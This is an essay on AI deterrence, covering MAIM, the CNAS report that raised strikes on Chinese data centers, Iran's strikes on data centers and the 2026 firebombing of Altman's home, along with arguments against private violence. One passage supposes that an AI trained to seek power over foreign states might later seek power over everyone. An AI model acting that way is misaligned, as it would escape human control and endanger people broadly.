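In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. They reasoned that a state that built a superintelligence could dominate every other state if it kept control of it, or get everyone killed if it didn't, so its rivals would have good reason to stop it in either case. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes their forecast that countries will launch cyberattacks on a rival's AI data centers, or even bomb them and their power supplies.

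Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They want to deter a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and would leave ordinary uses of AI alone. MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A country that launches nuclear missiles expects to lose its own cities, whereas a country whose AI project is sabotaged loses money and time. MAIM would discourage a race mainly by making it pointless, which it can do only if the sabotage works.

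States would climb an escalation ladder. They would begin by spying on a rival's project, go on to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks, and attack data centers physically only as a last resort. The standoff could stay peaceful under certain conditions:

- Every government knows what kind of project would provoke an attack.
- Rivals can see enough of one another's work, for example through inspections, to tell when a project is dangerous.
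- Developers put their largest data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- Leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their own country's survival.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual argument for an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are for one country, and only their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
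|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each country gets a higher payoff from racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing. If it cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to less than 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, unless sabotage is effective enough to cut the payoff when both race from 2 to below 0. A moderately effective threat therefore makes restraint possible but not certain, because each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

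Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the temptation to race is as strong as it appears in the table, because the winner might lose control of its AI or fail to gain lasting dominance. They also think the United States and China were not yet racing to build AGI in 2025. If so, a threat might do harm, because a government that announces it would bomb a data center to stop AGI also tells its rival that it considers AGI important enough to risk a war over.

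### Red lines, hidden computers and hardened targets

Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. But the threat only works if a government knows which of its own projects would provoke an attack. Nuclear powers can count warheads and missiles, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI this way and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. A developer could believe it was making a better programming assistant while a foreign intelligence service believed the developer was making a bid for world domination.

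Deterrence also requires everyone concerned to understand the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall a saying from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Kennedy reportedly said it when he heard that an American spy plane had strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the crisis. In an AI standoff, a company executive who hadn't heard about the threat might approve a larger training run.

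Covert sabotage makes misunderstandings more likely. An engineer may blame a failed training run on a software fault and restart the run, in which case the attack has deterred nobody. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems, and so overestimate its chances in a war. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent war by making threats public, whereas the lower steps of the MAIM ladder depend on secrecy.

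Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI for a while but not to stop it permanently, because algorithms and chips keep improving and developers are learning to spread training across several sites. One quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese computing power suggests that even extensive destruction would delay a country by roughly one to five years. A government could recover some of that time by taking over the computers that survived.

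How much such a delay would help depends on how people use it. If aligning a superintelligence takes thirty years, as Yudkowsky thought it easily might, a three-year delay would not save anyone unless governments used it to agree on a longer halt, which would be difficult just after an airstrike by one against another.

Developers will also defend their data centers better as the stakes rise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect tighter physical security, closer surveillance, and AI systems that find and repair software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Cyberattacks may already be weaker than MAIM assumes, since few have done severe and precisely targeted damage, even during wars between countries with strong hacking forces. If sabotage stopped working, the only threat left would be missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which one country wrongly believes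 that its rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular building, fires on it, and risks a nuclear response. A country that had fallen behind in cyber operations might lose confidence in its hackers and see missiles as its only protection, even while its rival still considered them a last resort.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China starting a war with the other over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Few governments would expect an attack early in a project, when it would achieve the most. By the time they took the threat seriously, the developer might have copied the AI to other sites and used it to strengthen its defenses. A crisis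 over Taiwan and its chip factories could also turn into a war over AI before anyone attacked a data center in China or the United States.

A long standoff might affect what kind of AI states build. A country under threat wants AI that can outwit and defeat its enemies, and a system trained to seek power over foreigners might later seek it over everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this risk seriously but note that states would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway. They also count slower progress as a benefit, since it gives researchers more time to work on alignment.

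They don't reject deterrence. A race to AGI would also make nuclear war more likely, and they can't say whether a race or a standoff would raise the risk more. They prefer cooperation, with verification and strong penalties for cheating, but think deterrence deserves more study in case a catastrophe looks imminent. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI also considers a standoff based on sabotage but prefers an internationally coordinated halt. A treaty addresses the problem of red lines best, because its members can agree on a written limit, measured in operations or chips, and send inspectors to check it. The treaty might not hold, but a threat that enforces a known limit is much less likely to cause an accidental war than one that each government interprets for itself.

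### The 2026 report on China and AGI

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific security program and a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report's summary makes nine recommendations and does not mention military strikes. The closest it comes is advising officials to rehearse, in an imagined crisis, what would lead them to act against a Chinese AGI project and what they would do. It also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first.

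The body of the report does discuss force. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that a country lagging behind could sabotage the leading country's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also wrote that Washington should consider bombing the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China had finished building it. According to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he warned that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

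At an online event that the Taiwanese news site SETN dated to September 3, Stokes later said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this with the early nuclear age, when officials had to learn how the weapons worked before they could make policy about them. Asking what evidence would justify an attack is sensible, since that evidence might be impossible to get. But the exercise can also make an attack seem like a normal option, and Chinese planners would probably hear about it.

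Headline writers soon dropped the qualifications. Wilkins's headline on September 4 kept the word "consider", but a week later Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the bombing as something Stokes had simply told the United States to do. The OECD's incident database entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the option as a proposal by the whole think tank. Its AI-written summary adds that critics widely consider the recommendation reckless. In China, the military news pages of China.com also reported a proposal for strikes, under a headline that called it reckless in the extreme. That phrase closely matches one used by William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who had said that striking data centers over what they might later do would be "the height of recklessness".

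Coverage of Yudkowsky's essay in 2023 left out its conditions in much the same way. The omission matters more in Stokes's case, because Stokes is a former official writing about a particular country. A Chinese reader who saw only the headlines would conclude that influential Americans wanted to bomb China, and might reasonably support hiding its data centers. In the same period, CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* (2026) also promoted an article in which Stokes and a colleague urged Trump to talk to Xi about military AI.

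Hartung's objection still applies when the idea's conditions are restored. CNAS's own summary gives further reason for doubt. It concludes that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, and that China's AI developers are not guided by the pursuit of AGI as Silicon Valley's are. If both judgments are right, an American strike might start a war to stop a project that China was not prioritizing and that would not necessarily have made it dominant.

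### Stopping a rival or stopping everyone

The strikes Stokes discussed would keep China from reaching AGI first. Yudkowsky's would keep anyone, including the United States, from building a superintelligence. MAIM lies between the two because each state acts to protect itself, but this could keep anyone from getting ahead.

| | Yudkowsky's ban | MAIM | Strikes to keep China from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
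| Who has to stop | Everyone | Any state that bids for dominance | China |
| Attacker's own AI work | Stops too | Continues short of such a bid | Continues |
| What the target gains by stopping | Its rivals stop as well | Its rivals fear sabotage too | Safety from attack, but its rival may win |

Whether a threat can work depends partly on what the threatened country gets for complying. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy could offer Khrushchev something in return for removing the missiles. A government that threatens to bomb China's data centers while racing toward AGI itself offers very little, because China could avoid the strikes only by losing the race, which is the outcome it fears. Under a ban that applied equally to both countries, China could stop without falling behind.

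The two kinds of strike also have different effects on the chance of ruin. Suppose an American and a Chinese project would each have a 10% chance of killing everyone if it built the first superintelligence, and that only the first one built affects the outcome. Destroying the Chinese project then leaves the chance of ruin at 10%, because the American project continues. If instead both countries would eventually have built one, with independent risks, destroying the Chinese project lowers the chance from 19% to 10%. The United States could reduce the danger further by using its longer lead to work more carefully, or increase it by hurrying to finish before China rebuilt or retaliated.

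A strike for advantage can therefore succeed militarily and still fail to satisfy premise 3. The case for such a strike also does not depend on premise 1, that ruin outranks every other harm. A strategist who thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy could support one to preserve American power, as states have fought preventive wars against rising rivals for centuries. Critics are right that fear of extinction can be used to defend bombing data centers, but the temptation to bomb them would exist without that fear.

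A government's motives for threatening data centers can be mixed. CNAS's summary includes loss of control among the ways AGI could affect the balance of power, and a government that wanted to win the race to AGI could easily say it was saving humanity. The best test of its sincerity would be whether it had halted its own large training runs and let others verify the halt. Otherwise, the countries it threatened would have little reason to believe it.

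### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Commercial data centers are large, fixed buildings that need constant power and cooling, and the attacks showed that a country much weaker than the United States can damage them with conventional weapons.

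The strikes are weaker evidence on whether an attack could stop a superintelligence. Iran hit sites across the Gulf, within easy reach of its drones. The largest AI data centers are deep inside the United States, where Iran could not have attacked them in the same way, and China's would be similarly hard for most countries to reach. An attacker trying to end an AI project would also have to find every copy of the model and enough of the computers that could train a new one.

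Iran attacked an American company's property in countries that host American forces as part of a war, not to avert AI ruin. It had not announced a limit on training, offered inspections or called for a halt to superintelligence, and bombing regional cloud services would have been a poor way to achieve such a halt. The attacks therefore provide no evidence that belief in AI doom leads states to violence, and no precedent for enforcing a ban.

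Wartime attacks on data centers may make a ban harder to enforce. A warning prevents miscalculation only if the target can recognize the purpose of an attack. Once armies treat data centers as ordinary targets in war, like bridges or power stations, a government whose data center had just exploded could not tell whether a coalition was enforcing a limit on AI or an enemy was beginning a general attack. If the country had nuclear weapons, its leaders might have only minutes to decide how to respond.

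## State force and private violence

A person who believes that AI will kill everyone could attack an AI company without waiting for a government to act. Critics have long said that the belief lets people justify such attacks, and in April 2026 they had a real case to cite.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to an outside gate at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Prosecutors allege that the man who threw it then went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb.

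Police say Moreno-Gama was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), says the document called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. It also says he admitted in the document to trying to kill Altman, and emailed a version to his former college the same day. Court papers quote a reference to "our impending extinction" and a statement that anyone who urges others to kill "must lead by example".

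According to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, state prosecutors filed eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. The possible penalties run from 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes Molotov cocktails under federal law. The US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials.

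Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", according to Newsday (2026). Ward also accused prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case to please a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. Police also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him, though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

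The court heard on July 8 that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows treatment in place of prosecution. Ward said the defense was not seeking diversion for now. She also said he had been in acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

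At that point no court had ruled on Moreno-Gama's guilt. There is little doubt that somebody threw a firebomb, since cameras recorded it, or that police arrested him at OpenAI's headquarters. The main dispute is over his state of mind. Attempted murder requires intent to kill. The document is strong evidence of that intent if he wrote it and meant it, but the defense says he was psychotic.

His known links to organized campaigners are slight. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, said he had no role in the group. He had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". This is PauseAI's own account, and the group has an obvious interest in distancing itself from him. Ward said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against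 the danger of AI.

### The charge against people who expect extinction

Critics draw two conclusions from cases like this. The first is that anyone who sincerely believes that everyone will die must think violence is justified. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, has made a version of this charge, as has the essay *The "Rational" Conclusion*. The second is that even if the belief does not justify violence, repeating it to millions of people may eventually lead an unstable person to attack somebody.

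The logical charge has some intuitive appeal. Most people would accept killing one person if it were the only way to save eight billion. People who expect extinction say that AI developers are about to kill eight billion. By this reasoning, anyone who expects extinction must approve of attacking the developers, and those who deny it either don't believe their own warnings or are hiding what they think.

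This argument leaves out premise 3, that the measure would lower the total chance of ruin. Someone can be certain that a disaster is coming and that a firebomb would do nothing to prevent it. Most of Yudkowsky's reply concerns this premise.

### Yudkowsky's reply

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* builds on the distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2023 between lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, and unlawful force. He adds that lawful force comes from a few sources, such as the city, the state and the country, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. Even under terrible rules, where a peasant may have to hand over two-thirds of the harvest, he at least knows how to stay alive.

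Yudkowsky then argues that only this kind of force could enforce a ban on superintelligence, because the ban has to hold in every country and no private attacker can impose that. If a product endangers only its willing customers, he would leave the matter to them and the company. He would leave harms to people nearby, such as those from cigarette smoke, to local law. But a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so if Iceland alone allowed the work, data centers there could still end the world.

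Stopping one person or company would not help much either. Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he tried to shut down the laboratory. If Google stopped all its AI research, the researchers would go elsewhere. Something similar nearly happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Almost all the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in his job within five days.

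Yudkowsky contrasts AI with causes in which partial success counts. Someone who prevents one coal plant from opening has made the world slightly cooler, but shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity; everyone would just die slightly later. He concludes that private violence would not work even for someone who had abandoned all morality. He compares it to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's terminal cancer, which would not work however certain the diagnosis.

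He adds that violence would make things worse because a treaty needs the support of the public and politicians, and a movement that resorts to violence loses their sympathy. He notes that some accelerationists have taunted people who fear extinction for not being violent. He argues that they would hardly do that if they thought violence would slow AI down.

One reader objected that the puppies are a poor analogy, because nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas Altman has some influence over AI. An attacker might think that removing him would delay AI development. Another reader suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives into quitting. The objection is fair, but Yudkowsky's argument about replacement applies to both hopes. If a frightened executive resigns, the company can appoint a successor and hire guards for that person.

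### Whether lawful force has to be state force

Another objection concerns the line between lawful and unlawful force. A commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but saw no argument that states always punish predictably and private groups always act as vigilantes. Some governments punish people at whim. The commenter argued that when the English Parliament fought Charles I in the 1640s, its use of force was legitimate because it upheld rules that the king was breaking, not because Parliament was part of the state.

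A terrorist can also make violence quite predictable and avoidable by publishing a demand, such as "Stop training AI and I will leave you alone," and attacking only those who refuse it. If predictability were all that mattered, such a threat would be nearly as legitimate as a law.

Yudkowsky's best answer is that the sources of force must also be few. An executive might be able to satisfy one attacker's demands, but not those of every possible attacker, since the next could insist that the company build AI faster. A legislature, unlike private attackers, can settle these disagreements with a single rule. This is a good reason to prefer one public authority to many private ones, though some of the rules that authority enforces may still be unjust.

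### If violence worked

Yudkowsky says he will not belabor the point that people who fear extinction may have morals, because some readers would find it unconvincing. He relies instead on one answer meant to persuade everybody, that private violence "would not work." This answer's weakness is that it depends on facts about the AI industry. If one engineer held the secret of superintelligence and nobody else could rediscover it for thirty years, Yudkowsky's main objection to killing that engineer would no longer apply.

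The answer is also fragile in less fanciful cases. Yudkowsky concedes that losing some researchers would delay AI slightly. Suppose the delay from an attack raised the chance of an effective treaty by *a*, while public anger at the attack lowered it by *b*. The attack would then reduce the chance of ruin whenever

*a* > *b*.

Yudkowsky is probably right that *b* is larger, but both numbers are tiny and nobody can measure them. Someone who accepted premise 1, that ruin outranks every other harm, would have to approve of the attack if *a* were larger than *b* by one part in a billion, because the victim's death would count for nothing in comparison with ruin. Anyone who gives that death its ordinary weight has a much firmer reason to reject the attack.

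There are at least four other grounds for condemning private attacks, and some are more convincing than others in the case of the lone engineer.

**Authority.** Thomas Aquinas held that private people may not wage war, because they can take their grievances to court. By this standard a lone attacker fails premise 5, which requires the standing to use force. People who fear AI can vote, sue and campaign, and these methods sometimes work. Yudkowsky recalls telling politicians that their proposed national ban on new data centers would not stop a superintelligence built abroad. They later added a provision against exporting data-center chips to countries without similar rules.

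The commenter who cited Charles I replied that people without any such recourse can be expected to defend themselves. Most people admire the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944, though no court had authorized them, so a lack of authority does not always make violence wrong. But Hitler was already murdering millions, and the officers had no election or free press to turn to, which put them in a very different position from someone who has campaigned against AI and so far lost.

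**Bias and error.** John Locke argued that people should not be judges in their own cases, because self-love makes them partial. Numbers make the problem worse. If 1,000 people fear extinction and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would help, the chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is

1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>,

or more than 99.99%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016: when anyone may act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most mistaken. "Attack only if you are sure" is therefore a dangerous rule even for a movement of mostly sensible people. States are subject to the same curse when any one of them may strike on its own judgment, but there are far fewer of them, and their officials can at least argue with one another first.

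Someone who believes that AI would cure cancer could decide that campaigners for a ban are condemning millions to death. If fear of extinction justifies attacks on executives, this person can claim the same justification for attacking the campaigners. A general rule against political violence protects both sides. Yudkowsky similarly says it is reasonable for society to penalize factions that seem to benefit from violence, since their leaders could otherwise send out assassins and disown them. This argument shows why nobody should teach or announce an exception, but not that the norm is worth more than humanity's survival if the two ever conflicted.

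An absolute ban on murder is the only one of the four that clearly forbids killing the lone engineer. A defender of the killing might answer that the engineer is not innocent, because building the machine makes a person responsible for the threat. But most accounts of self-defense also require the harm to be necessary to stop the threat, and killing somebody whom others would replace is closer to revenge than to defense. The ineffectiveness of such attacks is therefore a moral objection to them as well as a tactical one. A firebomb also endangers people who bear no responsibility for the threat. Prosecutors say the attack on Altman's home put a guard's life at risk, and Altman has a husband and a small child.

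The objection succeeds against Yudkowsky's reply taken alone, because "it would not work" can't explain why murder would be wrong if it did work. It gives much less support to critics who say that fear of extinction commits people to violence. Their argument requires a world in which one death would save everyone, and in that world their own principles might also permit the killing. Even there, anyone who could prove what the engineer was about to do could take the proof to the police, who could make an arrest. Private killing would then fail premise 4, because a milder measure would work equally well.

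### The record of violent and nonviolent campaigns

Yudkowsky says statistics show that nonviolent movements are more successful, especially in countries with functioning police, but he cites no study. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who published a comparison in 2008 and expanded it into the 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They classified each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success if its goal was fully met and the campaign had clearly contributed to that result.

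By that measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to participation. Joining a march requires less training and is less risky than joining a guerrilla army, and the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. Large, varied crowds are also more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

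Later critics argued that people may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, so the methods may get credit for victories that would have come anyway. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to correct for this statistically, but that is hard with so few cases. Critics also pointed out that many campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots. In 2018 the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley examined 103 countries that were not democracies and found that riots and similar unarmed violence were associated with moves toward political freedom. Success rates have also fallen. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, though only 8% of violent ones had.

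Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also disagreed about the evidence on whether violent protest works. One had reviewed research on protests and was 90% confident that peaceful ones work, 80% confident that violent ones don't, and unsure whether violence backfires. Another replied that academics don't want to publish a paper showing that violence works, and that successful movements play down their violent episodes afterwards. This reader added that former members of the Weathermen, who bombed American government buildings in the 1970s, later held university posts. A third answered that the careers of former members are weak evidence of whether the bombings achieved the group's aims.

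This evidence applies only indirectly to a man with a firebomb. The campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied had at least a thousand members and aimed to change who ruled a territory, while people who fear AI want a treaty. Research on smaller-scale violence is more relevant. In 2006, Max Abrahms found that 28 groups the United States listed as terrorist organizations had achieved about 7% of their policy goals. Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s moved white American voters toward the Democrats, while violent protests moved them toward the Republicans, probably by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

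The best evidence that one attacker can change history comes from a 2009 study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, which compared successful assassinations of national leaders with attempts that failed, often by luck. Killing a dictator made a country more likely to move toward democracy, but killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on the country's institutions. An AI company resembles a democracy in this respect because its board can appoint a successor. The finding supports Yudkowsky's argument about replacement, but it also confirms that "violence never works" is too strong.

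Public opinion in the United States also makes it harder for an attack to win support. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have surveyed Americans about political violence since 2022. Their director, Garen Wintemute, says in the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* that people who promote such violence lack public support and may suffer politically. The researchers also report that support for political violence fell in mid-2026, a few months after the attack on Altman's home.

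### What drives the threats

The charge that warnings of extinction push people toward violence is causal and needs different evidence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. That is some support for the charge, but people who already favor violence might also be more fearful in general. Fear of technology is also much broader than the belief that AI threatens human extinction, and can include worries about jobs, surveillance or children's use of phones.

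Anti-technology violence is much older than current fears about superintelligence. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995 because he thought industrial society had escaped human control and made people miserable. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* stresses that his successors do not share one ideology. Some want to dismantle all industry, while others belong to anarchist or fascist movements that have also come to oppose technology. Lubrano (2025), in *‘Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla’*, divides attacks on Tesla into reactions to Elon Musk's role in the Trump administration and a more organized anarchist campaign against technology, neither of which is motivated by fear that AI will kill everyone.

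Recent attacks connected with AI show a similar mix. Days after the firebombing, somebody in a passing car apparently fired a gun toward Altman's home. The same month, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a proposed data center said someone fired 13 shots at his house and left a note reading "no data centers". The note suggests a local dispute. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*, which describes both incidents, found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. By May, Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, saw a consolidating threat, but his examples include an arson attack by an anarchist cell.

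If the document is genuine, the firebombing is the case that best fits the critics' account. Talk of extinction seems to have played some part in it, since the document apparently used the word. But very many people have heard the same warnings, including many AI researchers who take the risk seriously and have not attacked one another's laboratories. If the defense is right about the psychosis, illness may explain why this man acted when others did not, and the warnings may explain his choice of target.

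AI companies also contribute to the fear. Axios observes that their leaders describe the technology in existential terms, and that some opponents feel shut out of a conversation between powerful executives and politicians. Many in the industry also say that nobody can stop AI, because a rival would build it anyway. Someone who believes that AI is deadly and that no law can stop it has less reason to bother with politics. This despair may plausibly make violence more tempting, but research so far offers little direct evidence either way. Yudkowsky tells his readers that a treaty could stop AI, which gives them a peaceful goal.

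He also rejects the demand that people stop issuing warnings because somebody might react violently. He argues that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful but can't prevent every act by a disturbed person, and that no important subject could be discussed under that rule. This is right, but leaders can still be careful about what they say. A campaigner can describe the danger fully without calling named executives murderers or publishing where they live.

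Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, warns against treating legitimate worries about technology as a security problem. If police watched everyone who thinks AI might cause extinction, they would mostly be watching researchers and peaceful campaigners. People planning an attack would also have another reason to avoid groups that might report them.
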